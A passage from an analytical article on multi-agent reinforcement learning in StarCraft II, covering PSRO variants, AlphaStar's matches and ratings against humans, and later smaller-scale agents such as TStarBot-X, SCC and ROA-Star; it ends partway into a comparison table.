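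Rectified PSRO, an earlier diversity method, fails on the same game because it trains each policy in the equilibrium only against opponents that policy already beats. Training against scissors produces rock, which always beats scissors, so the method never discovers the fourth option. Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's developers had found it more useful to do the reverse and have agents work on their weaknesses.

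On the AlphaStar matrix, the paper compares its diverse PSRO with self-play, ordinary PSRO, rectified PSRO and Pipeline PSRO, which trains several responses in parallel. Each method was run ten times. Diverse PSRO reached the lowest exploitability, close to zero, with fewer than 50 policies in its population, while the other methods levelled off at higher values. The members of these populations were mixtures of the 888 original policies, so a population of 50 may draw on more than 50 of them.

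Ordinary PSRO plateaued, although exact best responses would eventually bring it to the equilibrium of any finite matrix. Perez Nieves and colleagues moved an agent's mixture halfway towards the best row rather than adding the row itself, which resembles imperfect learning. The size of diverse PSRO's advantage probably depends on this choice.

### Saving matches

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the computation PSRO requires. In their version, Efficient PSRO, the mixture of opponents changes while the new policy trains, so each side adapts to the other. The new policy is unrestricted, but its opponent can only mix policies already in the population. The training games determine the mixture, so the algorithm can skip the matches that normally fill in the payoff matrix.

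Those matches can use the most computation. In the poker experiments, ordinary PSRO trained 100 policies for 10,000 games each, or one million games in total. Filling in a 100-by-100 matrix took another ten million, at 1,000 games per pairing. Efficient PSRO was more than 50 times faster in these experiments and needed less than a tenth as many games as the methods that did not train in parallel.

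On the AlphaStar matrix, Zhou and colleagues compared Efficient PSRO with the same four baselines and with Mixed-Oracles, which combines the opponents into a single policy before training against them. Efficient PSRO reached lower exploitability than all five, and did so faster. Its population was less diverse than some of the others by the measure Perez Nieves and colleagues had proposed. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign of efficiency, since the algorithm lowered exploitability further with less variety. It also means that a higher diversity score does not guarantee that a population is harder to exploit, even on this matrix. The comparison left out diverse PSRO, so it does not show which of the two new methods is better.

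### What success on the matrix shows

An algorithm tested on the matrix chooses among 888 finished policies, or mixes them, and looks up the result in the matrix instead of playing StarCraft. To find the best response to any mixture, a computer calculates the average result of every row and takes the highest. A laptop can do the roughly 790,000 multiplications in a fraction of a second. In the league, by contrast, a main exploiter could train for about a day and still fail to find a weakness.

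The matrix therefore tests how well an algorithm chooses opponents when good responses are readily available. Researchers can repeat the test many times and measure exploitability exactly, which is an advantage over a single expensive training run. But the test leaves out the hardest part of StarCraft, learning new strategies, because every strategy in the matrix is already fully trained.

Some of the algorithms also benefit from information that a real league would not have. Diverse PSRO checks every available row of the matrix and adds the most unusual one. In StarCraft, researchers would have to train each candidate and play its matches before making that comparison. The test puts Efficient PSRO at a disadvantage, because its main benefit is avoiding matches, and the matrix already contains their results.

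Exploitability is also measured only against the 888 recorded policies, so a new counter like X could raise a low score. The real league may well lack such counters, because Han and colleagues found that exploiters built on AlphaStar's design produced little variety.

The structure of the matrix may also make the task easier. Most of the league's equilibrium weight fell on recent players, and its results follow a strong ranking, so a small population that includes the right late players could be hard to exploit. Good results here from a population of fewer than 50 are therefore weak evidence that 50 policies would be enough for StarCraft II.

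### The exploitability of a population

Research on PSRO has continued, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proposed a different way to decide which policy to add. They distinguish the exploitability of one mixture from that of a whole population. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve:

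PE(Π) = min ε(σ), over all mixtures σ of the policies in Π,

where ε(σ) is the exploitability of σ against every strategy in the full game.

Suppose the population contains only early attack and early defence. Its own equilibrium is to play early defence every time, which fast economy exploits by 20 percentage points. If the population instead plays early attack a third of the time, fast economy wins only 56.7% of games, and the strongest opponent is X, which wins 60% against either opening. No mixture of the two can do better, so the population exploitability is 10 points, half that of the equilibrium mixture.

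At this stage ordinary PSRO adds fast economy, which leaves the population's exploitability at 10 points. Adding X would have reduced exploitability to zero. PSRO does not find X because it searches for a response to early defence alone.

In each round, Global PSRO trains responses to several mixtures, 16 in the published settings. One mixture comes from a standard method and the others are random. A single neural network takes the mixture as an input and learns all the responses together. The algorithm then estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each response. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the strongest opponent it found while making that estimate. In the example, X is the best response to a mixture of one third early attack and two thirds early defence, so the algorithm could find X before it finds fast economy.

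Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method that chooses its mixture using only results within the population can avoid the worst case. For every such method and any N, there is a game with N strategies in which the method either adds all N or never reaches an equilibrium. Each game is built to defeat a particular method, so the theorem does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

The experiments used two small poker games, Liar's Dice and the card game Goofspiel, and did not include the AlphaStar matrix. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, Global PSRO reached an estimated population exploitability of 0.046 after 153.6 million steps, against 0.193 for PSRO with a Nash equilibrium and 0.132 for the best competing method. Ordinary PSRO did slightly better in Kuhn poker, the smallest game. (These figures average the two players' gains, while the earlier studies add them. If a win scores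 +1 and a loss −1, X's 10-point advantage is 0.2 on the newer scale and 0.4 on the older one.)

These games are far simpler than StarCraft, but the test is more complete because, in the poker games and Liar's Dice, the researchers could calculate exploitability against every possible strategy, including ones that no algorithm had found. Nobody can do this for the full game of StarCraft II, where researchers would instead have to train strong exploiters for every candidate population. Global PSRO's calculation would be easy on the AlphaStar matrix, but it would cover only the 888 strategies in the matrix.

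### Training populations in the game itself

Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, trained StarCraft II agents to study the choice of opponents. Each population had four agents, with no exploiters or frozen copies. The agents used AlphaStar's network design and started by imitating human play. They played only Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, for 3 billion training steps. If the two studies count steps in the same way, each agent in AlphaStar's league trained for about 60 times as long.

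The populations differed in their interaction graphs, which specify the opponents each agent trains against. The connections can go one way, so agent A may train to beat B while B does not train against A. The choice of graph matters a great deal when strategies beat each other in a cycle, because each opponent pushes the agent towards a different reply, and these pressures may cancel out if the agent faces all of them at once. It would matter little in a game with a strict ranking, where getting better against one opponent helps against all of them.

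Garnelo and colleagues compared five graphs in StarCraft II:

- **All-to-all:** every agent trains against the whole population, including itself.
- **Self-play:** every agent trains only against itself.
- **Cycle:** the agents form a ring, and each trains against one other.
- **Hierarchical cycle:** three agents form a ring, and the fourth trains against all three.
- **Rectified Nash:** agents in the population's equilibrium train against those they beat, and the others use self-play.

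The test opponents were simple agents that each followed a prescribed strategy. The win rate below is the best agent's average against all of them, for each population. The next column shows how many of the 19 Protoss unit types appeared in at least 5% of games, averaged over the four agents. The last column gives the largest difference in how often the two most similar agents built any one unit, calculated from the published diversity scores.

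| Interaction graph | Win rate of best agent | Unit types in use | Difference between most similar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 47% | 17 | 62 points |
| Hierarchical cycle | 46% | 14 | 54 points |
| Self-play | 44% | 10 | 0 points |
| Rectified Nash | 43% | 12 | 17 points |
| Cycle | 30% | 14 | 35 points |

The graphs changed what the agents built much more than how often they won. Self-play produced at least two agents with the same habits, yet its best agent's win rate was within three points of that of the best agent in the all-to-all population. Garnelo and colleagues give no error ranges for these win rates, so only the simple cycle's poor result stands out. Counting units is also a crude measure of diversity, because two agents can build the same army and use it very differently.

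All five populations scored zero on a stricter measure, relative population performance, because each faced at least one test opponent that none of its four agents ever beat. The researchers therefore reported average win rates instead. The agents had much less training than AlphaStar's, but these results show how far a real population can be from the near-zero exploitability that algorithms reach by choosing among finished policies.

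Garnelo and colleagues had also tried nine graphs, including these five, on variants of rock-paper-scissors and on Colonel Blotto. In those games, one-way cycles encouraged agents to specialise, while agents that all trained against one another tended to converge on the same strategy. In StarCraft II, however, the all-to-all population had the most variety, and rectified Nash collapsed onto a single agent and never recovered. They therefore warn against applying training methods from very simple games directly to complex ones.

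## AlphaStar against human players

In December 2018 an early version of DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten private games against two professionals. In 2019 later versions played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, and earned ratings on the same scale as human players. These ratings are better evidence of general strength than the private wins, because the Battle.net games covered all three races, several maps and many more opponents.

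| | December 2018 | Final version on Battle.net, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players who had opted in |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, as and against |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Agents | A different one in each game | One per race |
| View | Everything its units could see, at once | Limited by a camera |
| Opponents knew they faced AlphaStar | Yes | No |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

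### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar first played Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who specialises in Zerg but played Protoss, and won 5–0 on 12 December. A week later, agents with more training beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, 5–0. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, puts MaNa at about 13th in that year's world championship standings. Korzekwa takes the result as evidence that AlphaStar played at a high professional level, but not as proof that it was the stronger player in general.

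Five games are a small sample. A player would win all five against an equally strong opponent about 3% of the time. MaNa also faced a new agent in every game, so what he learned about one opponent's habits was of limited use against the next.

On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced the results, and MaNa played a live game against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. He won with raids that exposed the prototype's poor handling of its units. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or AlphaStar may have had easily exploitable flaws all along, which MaNa found in his sixth game. The prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. League agents with about that much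 training lost 94% of their games against those agents. Korzekwa therefore favours the first two explanations, though he finds the third hard to dismiss, and one game is not enough to distinguish between them.

DeepMind estimated that agents with and without the camera both exceeded 7,000 MMR on its internal leaderboard. Later that year, the best final agent reached 6,275 MMR against human players. Tighter action limits may explain part of the difference, and the internal estimates may also have been too high.

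### The Battle.net ratings

AlphaStar played on the European server. Most players there had opted in to playing against it, and Battle.net chose its opponents from among them. Blizzard had changed the map pool a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four maps that remained from the old pool instead of retraining for all seven. Human players can also exclude maps, but must keep at least four.

AlphaStar lost its anonymity when players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), a reprint of a report in *Nature*. At the time, DeepMind was testing a version with 27 days of league training, which had reached the top 0.5% of players. DeepMind stopped that test while the version's rating was still rising, and spread the final version's games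 over several accounts.

After 44 days of training, the final version played 30 games with each race. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues place it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server, so at most about 180 players were above it. The Grandmaster league holds 200 players in each region.

The researchers calculated these ratings with Blizzard's model of win probability. If AlphaStar's rating is r and the opponent's is s, the model gives

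P(AlphaStar wins) ≈ Φ((r − s) / 568),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 284 points gives 69%, and a lead of 568 gives 84%. Each possible value of r assigns a probability to the 30 observed results, and the researchers chose the value that made those results most likely. As a check, they applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and obtained 6,334, against an average of 6,336 reported by Battle.net.

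An MMR estimate based on thirty games is quite uncertain. If every game is an even match, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. Near an even match, the model's win probability rises by 0.07 percentage points for each point of MMR. Dividing 9.1 by 0.07 gives a standard error of about 130 MMR, and a 95% margin of roughly 255 MMR either way. Reducing the standard error to 50 MMR would take about 200 games per race.

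AlphaStar won 18 games each as Terran and Zerg, so the standard error for those races is about 130 points. It won 25 as Protoss, and because lopsided results measure the size of a lead less precisely, the standard error there is closer to 155. The 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is therefore a little over two standard errors of the difference, which is fair evidence that the Protoss agent was stronger. The gaps between Terran and the other two races could easily be due to chance, as could the 59-point gap between the Protoss agent and TLO.

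A win rate of 25 in 30 also implies that the typical opponent was rated about 550 points below AlphaStar. The Protoss rating therefore depends mostly on how reliably AlphaStar beat players well below 6,275, and much less on its games against the best players. The standard error covers only luck in such games and does not account for how the results would change if opponents knew they were playing AlphaStar.

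### Speed, precision and the camera

After the December games, DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions, not to faster clicking, quicker reactions or the unrestricted view. AlphaStar had averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after 350 milliseconds on average. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had raised his count and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

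Short bursts of actions matter more than average actions per minute (APM). In the second game against MaNa, Korzekwa found that MaNa's five-second peak was higher than AlphaStar's, at 615 APM against 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while it moved units individually, concentrated fire on weak targets and lifted enemy units off the ground.

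Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of games between professionals. Their combat APM, averaged over five seconds, mostly peaked between 200 and 350, and he could not confirm any peak above about 450 that was free of repeated clicks and orders to buildings. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions and over 500 on six. Its lowest peak in those wins was just under 500, whereas one professional had won a tournament game with a combat peak of 215. Korzekwa is not an expert player and judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match.

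Speed also changes which strategies are worth playing. AlphaStar often built large numbers of Stalkers, Protoss units that can teleport a short distance. Players normally counter Stalkers with Immortals. Irpan (2019), in a blog post on the matches, suggests that AlphaStar got around this counter by controlling its Stalkers so well that it could force a win early. Building so many Stalkers may therefore have been a good decision for AlphaStar, but a slower player who copied the plan would probably lose to the Immortals.

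On Battle.net, AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds. DeepMind counts a selection, command and target as one action, though the game's own counter may register three. Moving the camera also counted as an action. On the game's counter, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 APM depending on its race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. Human peaks were also higher, but they include the same kind of padding as MaNa's. Replays from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar are better evidence that the limit worked. In the replays Korzekwa checked, APM peaked at no more than 380, and the highest peak occurred outside combat.

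Other differences remained:

- **Precision.** AlphaStar never misclicked. It chose targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map, which was coarser than a mouse within the camera's view but finer than a person's clicks on the overview map.
- **Selection.** It could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map. People have to assign groups to keys in advance or draw boxes around units.
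- **Information.** It received a list of units with exact properties, including some that people must infer or remember, such as the time until a unit can fire again. Enemy units outside the camera appeared only as positions with an owner.
- **Delay.** Each action took about 110 milliseconds to reach the game. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look next, on average after 370 milliseconds. It could therefore respond faster than a person to something that happened just before a scheduled look, and much more slowly to something that happened just after one.

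DeepMind's tests of individual components address only part of the complaint. Networks trained purely by imitation beat the elite built-in AI in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it, so the camera made the game harder. But MaNa was a far better opponent than the built-in AI, so this result does not show how much the unrestricted view helped against him. In the speed tests described earlier, agents became weaker when DeepMind loosened the action limit. An agent allowed a quarter of the normal number of actions still reached a test rating of 1,419, compared with 1,540 for the normal agent. AlphaStar could evidently play well against other programs at less than full speed, but no version with such a low limit played people.

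TLO, who advised DeepMind and is an author of the article, wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He found it better than people in some ways and worse in others, and noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. But Scientific American reports that players who studied replays of the 27-day version saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. Both judgements are informal, and TLO's connection to the project is a reason not to treat his as independent.

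*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no comparison between human and AI players can be completely fair. It lists seven ways players may differ: perception, action, practice, recorded knowledge, computation, the effects of emotion and fatigue, and knowledge of the world outside the game. Camera and action limits address only the first two. The agents that played MaNa, for example, had up to 200 years of game time each, while he had no chance to study them. AlphaStar, however, lacked the common-sense knowledge that walls block movement or that a trapped army is useless. Removing every difference would require a machine that was essentially a human being with a human history.

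That standard is too strict for most purposes, and Canaan and colleagues do not conclude that game results are worthless. They point out that greater knowledge or calmer nerves count as skill in contests between people, but observers may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. They also mention a defence of the December agents based on the argument that a method meant for practical problems should exploit whatever a computer does well. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that the training method works. It does not support DeepMind's stronger claim that AlphaStar won through better decisions, because that claim requires a way to separate decisions from execution.

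### What a prepared opponent could do

Opponents on Battle.net were not told they were playing AlphaStar, so that they would play as they normally do. This also meant that they could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues state that these games do not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar was to exploitation under repeated play. A player who always attacks early may do well against strangers but is easy to beat once an opponent knows the habit. AlphaStar was less predictable than such a player because its network chose actions at random according to learned probabilities. But it was frozen during the final test, so unlike its opponents, it could not learn from a defeat.

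Korzekwa describes replays in which suspected AlphaStar accounts walled themselves into their own bases, crowded their armies into dangerous bottlenecks to reach a single enemy unit, and kept using tactics that were failing. The blog post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) describes a Terran game in which AlphaStar trapped new units behind its own factories. It destroyed a factory instead of lifting it out of the way, then began rebuilding it before the units could leave. A commenter on the post traced the game to the 27-day version, so it does not show that the final agent made the same mistake.

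The public could play AlphaStar on computers in the arcade at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019, as Mamiit (2019) reported in *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion and a Zerg player, also played against it there. In a comment, the blog post's author gives the score as 4–1 to AlphaStar, which won three games as Protoss and one as Zerg and lost one as Terran. Two of the wins were very narrow. In the Terran game, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack long after Serral had moved on to stronger units.

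Another commenter objects that being world champion is poor preparation for playing AlphaStar. Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment. A streamer who played at the same event under similar conditions won 7–3 and, the commenter says, had largely figured out how AlphaStar played by the end. Neither score is conclusive, because a player with an even chance in each game would win at least four of five games 19% of the time and at least seven of ten 17% of the time. Together, though, the scores are a reason to doubt that a person's rating against other people predicts how well they will do against AlphaStar once they have played it a few times.

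Go provides a much clearer case of a strong program with an exploitable weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of games by steering KataGo into a rare kind of blunder. Amateurs could beat the attacker, and human experts learned to use the same trick. In 2024 a follow-up study tested three defences, including repeated training against such attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

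AlphaStar's exploiters searched in a similar way, but only for a day or two at a time, and none trained against the final agents after DeepMind froze them. The Go result shows that a program can earn an excellent rating against ordinary opponents and still have such a flaw, though it does not prove that AlphaStar had one. Churchill, who has long studied StarCraft programs, told *Nature* (reprinted in Scientific American) that he thought AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

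### Strategic reasoning or learned openings

The blog post argues more broadly that AlphaStar hardly does the "strategy" part of real-time strategy. In this view, it has a few solid openings for each race and executes them with superb control, but it does not adjust in advance by reasoning about how an opponent could answer its plan. Instead, it relied on league training, which replaced agents that lost to a counter another agent had learned. Covering as many possibilities this way as people consider would take more computation than even DeepMind could afford.

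The league's Zerg agents relied heavily on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents rarely practised against a Zerg player who survived into the late game. If the argument is right, people who played that way should do better against those agents. Serral's win fits this prediction, but the Battle.net results are too few to test it properly, since 30 games per race leave only a handful for some pairings.

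Scouting can provide evidence of reasoning, because a player who scouts well changes plans according to what the scout finds. One commenter first wrote that AlphaStar watched for enemy armies but ignored buildings, which reveal what the opponent intends to make next. He withdrew this claim after Oriol Vinyals and TLO showed counterexamples on a StarCraft programme. In one, AlphaStar checked for a Lair, the building that gives Zerg access to more advanced units. Vinyals and TLO acknowledged that AlphaStar scouted less well than it did other things, and that this held back its other strategies.

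Other commenters dispute that learned responses and reasoning are fundamentally different. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a professional level even when it uses only its network, without searching ahead, and it handles positions that never appeared in training. One commenter asks how this differs from the "if I see X, I do Y" behaviour that critics attribute to AlphaStar. Another points out that AlphaGo Zero's network was trained on the results of searches, so it could learn from moves that nobody played. StarCraft's hidden information and enormous number of possible actions rule out that kind of search. The first commenter accepts that search helps, but thinks it mainly makes learning faster and more stable.

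Replays cannot establish what goes on inside the network, but researchers could test how the agent responds to scouting. They could take a recorded game, change only the enemy building that a scout sees, and measure whether the agent's later choices change in a sensible direction. They could then repeat this with combinations of buildings that were rare in the league. If the agent responded well only to familiar combinations, that would suggest it had memorised counters. Good responses to rare ones would be evidence of a more general ability.

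AlphaStar's best-known novelty was building more workers than its mineral fields could use efficiently. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) lists this among its decisions that were questionable by professional standards. Irpan thought the choice reasonable because spare workers protect the economy against raids, although they delay the second base. Almost two years later, a commenter on the blog post counted about 1,000 games in the GSL, a leading Korean tournament, and knew of none in which a professional had overbuilt workers for that reason. Professionals may have been too conservative, or the extra workers may have been worthwhile only for a player with AlphaStar's control and opponents. AlphaStar's wins alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it used the extra workers and its exceptional control in the same games.

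## Later full-game agents built with less computing power

Later groups built smaller leagues, usually for one race on one map, and tested their agents against invited players rather than repeating AlphaStar's full training run. Their work is a partial check on AlphaStar, because it shows that other teams can reach a high level with similar methods and shows which parts of the league stop working with less computing power.

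### Why a smaller copy of the league failed

TStarBot-X, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, plays only Zerg against Zerg. Han and colleagues first tried a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Compared with AlphaStar, it produced game data at 1/73 of the speed and trained on data at 1/30 of the speed. The main agent kept improving, but in several repeated runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks.

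The exploiters were the main problem. At Tencent's speed, training an exploiter for as many steps as AlphaStar's before each reset would have taken more than ten days, so the league would rarely have gained a new opponent. Exploiters trained for less time were too weak to challenge the main agent. They also started out weaker than AlphaStar's, because Tencent's imitation network sometimes lost to Platinum players, while Han and colleagues place AlphaStar's imitation network at Diamond, one rank higher.

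Tencent therefore designed exploiters that could keep what they had learned. An "evolutionary" exploiter continues from the earlier version that did best against the main agent. That can fill the league with strong but similar opponents, so the full run used an "adaptive" exploiter, which continues from the version with the highest win rate between 20% and 50% against the main agent. If no version falls in that range, it returns to an imitation network. Continuing from earlier versions restores some of the inheritance that DeepMind had dropped from its final league. Six of the eight exploiters started from Tencent's strategy-specific networks, which covered plans such as an attack with workers.

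Two other changes helped the main agent. Hand-written rules taught it a few standard responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. A new penalty discouraged it from playing the first four minutes of a game very differently from its own version of about twelve hours earlier. In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, the rules helped slightly, and the penalty brought a large further gain. Because the rules taught TStarBot-X some of its sensible reactions to scouting, those reactions are not evidence that a league can discover them.

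TStarBot-X's full training run took 57 days on 144 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs) and 13,440 processor cores. The agent then won 35 of 36 games against four invited players. It won all 24 games against two players who normally play other races and were in Master, the league below Grandmaster, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters with experience as Zerg. One of the Grandmasters found it weak at fighting in several places at once.

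### Starting exploiters from the main agent

The Beijing company inspir.ai built SCC (StarCraft Commander) and trained it in Terran mirror matches on the map Triton. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) also found that exploiters took longer to catch up as the league improved. They addressed this with agent branching, which starts an exploiter as a copy of the current main agent and rewards it for following a chosen z, the summary of a human player's build order and units.

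The main agent could already roughly follow these summaries. Depending on the summary, it won between 35% and 65% of games against a version of itself that was free to choose its own strategy. An exploiter that starts with one of the best summaries therefore wins more than half its games against its target from the beginning. Branching also produced strong versions of a common early attack with Reapers (fast Terran infantry). Exploiters rewarded only for winning had struggled to learn this attack.

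SCC ran about 1,000 games at once for each agent, compared with 16,000 for AlphaStar. Wang and colleagues put SCC's training speed at 800 steps per second against AlphaStar's 50,000, which is about 62 times as fast. But AlphaStar used each step twice and its figure counts both uses, so it processed new experience only about 31 times as fast. Wang and colleagues do not give the total number of GPUs.

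Some of what SCC learned evidently carried over beyond the map and matchup used in its reinforcement learning. On Catalyst, a map it had not trained on, the imitation network beat a cheating built-in Zerg AI in 9% of games. After reinforcement learning against only Terran opponents on Triton, the agent won 96%. A scripted opponent is a limited test, however, and the imitation data had already covered all three opposing races.

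SCC won 17 of 20 games against four ranked players, who played five games each but faced different versions of the agent. A Grandmaster rated 5,500 lost 3–2 to a version trained for 39 days, and one rated 5,200 lost 5–0 to a version trained for 47 days. SCC's better score against the second player may reflect a stronger agent, a weaker opponent or luck. In June 2020 the final agents beat two professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Agents equal in strength to their opponents would win all four games about 6% of the time.

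SCC played against TIME with large numbers of landed Vikings, which are aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Wang and colleagues report that some players then began to use the strategy themselves. If so, it was useful even without SCC's control of its units. Nobody has established the same for AlphaStar's extra workers.

SCC averaged about 400 actions per minute (APM) late in training, with peaks below 1,000. Its developers call this comparable to top players, while *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* says it far exceeds human speed. SCC's average is close to MaNa's in 2018, but human totals include redundant actions, so the second view is more convincing unless a similar share of SCC's actions was redundant.

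### An agent that professionals could study

That paper describes ROA-Star, another Tencent agent, which trained in Protoss mirror matches on Kairos Junction. ROA-Star divides most of its exploiters into two kinds. "Exploitative" exploiters start from the current main agent and refine one of its most successful summaries. "Explorative" exploiters start from human play and practise a summary that the main agent follows badly.

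The second kind needed a different reward. AlphaStar's edit-distance reward gives partial credit for a similar build order, so an agent can earn it by making the common units and leaving out the building the plan depends on. ROA-Star gives credit only up to the first mistake and trains the agent directly on the item it should have built. In tests on six unusual build orders, exploiters using the new method reached the last item correctly in 50% to 80% of attempts, while those using AlphaStar's reward never did.

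ROA-Star also has a network that predicts what the opponent has built out of sight. Every 30 seconds, the agent earns a reward if new information has made the prediction more accurate, which encourages it to scout. The developers compared versions of the agent after five days of training, using each main agent's lowest win rate against any main agent from the comparison runs. This rate was 6% with a copy of AlphaStar's method, 19% with opponent prediction alone, 21% with the new exploiters alone and 50% with both. The developers made the AlphaStar copy themselves and trained it only briefly, so the results do not show how ROA-Star would fare against DeepMind's final agent.

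ROA-Star faced a much harder human test than the other small-league agents. Three professionals who specialise in Protoss each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during breaks, and the developers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two chose to be paid more for wins than for losses. ROA-Star finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was then the second-ranked Protoss player. They won one match each, and ROA-Star won three of the five games.

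The paper calls ROA-Star superhuman, but 35 wins in 65 games suggest rough parity with these professionals. Its win rate also fell as they learned how it played. It won a best-of-five against each of the three, so in each series that ended 10–10 it won at most seven of the remaining 15 games. None of them found a plan that beat it every time, which is evidence of robustness that AlphaStar's anonymous games could not provide. ROA-Star's developers also point to published Battle.net replays in which Grandmasters beat AlphaStar by building Photon Cannons beside its base.

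The saving in computation was smaller than the paper's phrase "orders of magnitude" suggests. Each of the four agents used 64 V100 GPUs and 4,600 processor cores for 50 days, slightly more cores than an AlphaStar agent used. The main agent trained for 4.4 × 10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 1.9 × 10¹¹ for AlphaStar's main agent. The reduction in training steps was about fourfold per agent and 13-fold for the whole league.

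### What other researchers can run

In 2022, the Chinese company SenseTime announced that its agent DI-star had reached parity with top professionals in "multiple games" after five weeks of training. That description is too vague to compare with a match record. But OpenDILab's open-source release, *DI-star*, includes trained agents for Zerg mirror matches, so anyone can play them and look for flaws.

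Tencent released TStarBot-X's code and trained networks too. DeepMind has published AlphaStar's network designs and tools for learning from replays. These help others repeat the imitation stage, but they still have to build their own league.

Some researchers reduce the computing power needed by simplifying the agent's decisions. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extracted common sequences of actions from expert games and trained an agent to choose among them. The agent beat the built-in AI with very little computing power, but an agent built this way has much less to learn about controlling the game.

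### Learning only from recorded games

DeepMind later reduced the computing power needed to compare agents by removing new games from training. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It uses about 1.4 million games by human players rated above 3,500 MMR, covering all three races and ten maps. Each game provides one example from each player's side. Researchers may run new matches to test an agent, but not to train it.

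Every method on the benchmark can reuse the same recordings, whereas AlphaStar's league had to keep playing because each change in its agents required new data. A new agent needs to play only seven fixed opponents: six trained reference agents and one built-in AI. Training still takes a lot of computing power. Most reference agents processed about 10 billion observations, and the researchers had the resources for only one run of each setting they tested.

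The simplest reference agent imitates human players, and another is trained further on games won by strong players. Two "actor-critic" agents also learn from game results. They estimate from human games who is likely to win, then favour actions that improved the player's chances. The last two use MuZero, a DeepMind method that learns a model of how a game develops, and one of them searches ahead with that model while playing.

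| Agent | Elo | Lowest win rate against a reference opponent | Win rate against "very hard" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero with search | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| Actor-critic with extra weighting | 1,563 | 43% | 97% |
| Actor-critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
| Imitation with extra training | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| MuZero without search | 1,425 | 30% | 92% |
| Imitation | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
| AlphaStar, final version | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

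Mathieu and colleagues call the middle column robustness. Their formula subtracts the lowest win rate from one, but the published values are evidently the lowest win rates themselves, since AlphaStar scores 100%. The top agent scores 50% because its test opponents include itself.

Searching ahead added 153 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 71% of games against the version without search. Limited search can therefore help in StarCraft II, despite the hidden information and the number of possible actions. The agent considered about 20 sampled actions at a time and used search only to choose the type and timing of each action. Agents that were also trained on search results soon repeated a few actions whose value they had overestimated.

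Offline agents are prone to this kind of error because they cannot try an action and see it fail. Several standard methods did no better than imitation, and one, deep Q-learning, never beat the built-in AI. Winning is also an unreliable sign of good play in the recordings, since the winner of a game between weak players may have played worse than the loser of a professional game.

None of the reference agents had a memory. In one comparison, an agent trained by imitation beat the built-in AI in 84% of games without memory and 70% with the type of memory AlphaStar used. The interface keeps showing the last known state of enemy buildings, so the agents did not need to remember everything a scout had found. Even so, agents can beat this AI without remembering things for a long time, which is what makes scouting difficult for people.

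### Why the headline results do not share a scale

Surveys often discuss these agents together, although the agents' records come from very different tests. For example, *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses AlphaStar alongside SCC.

| Agent | Matchup and map | Interface and speed | Computing | Human opponents | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
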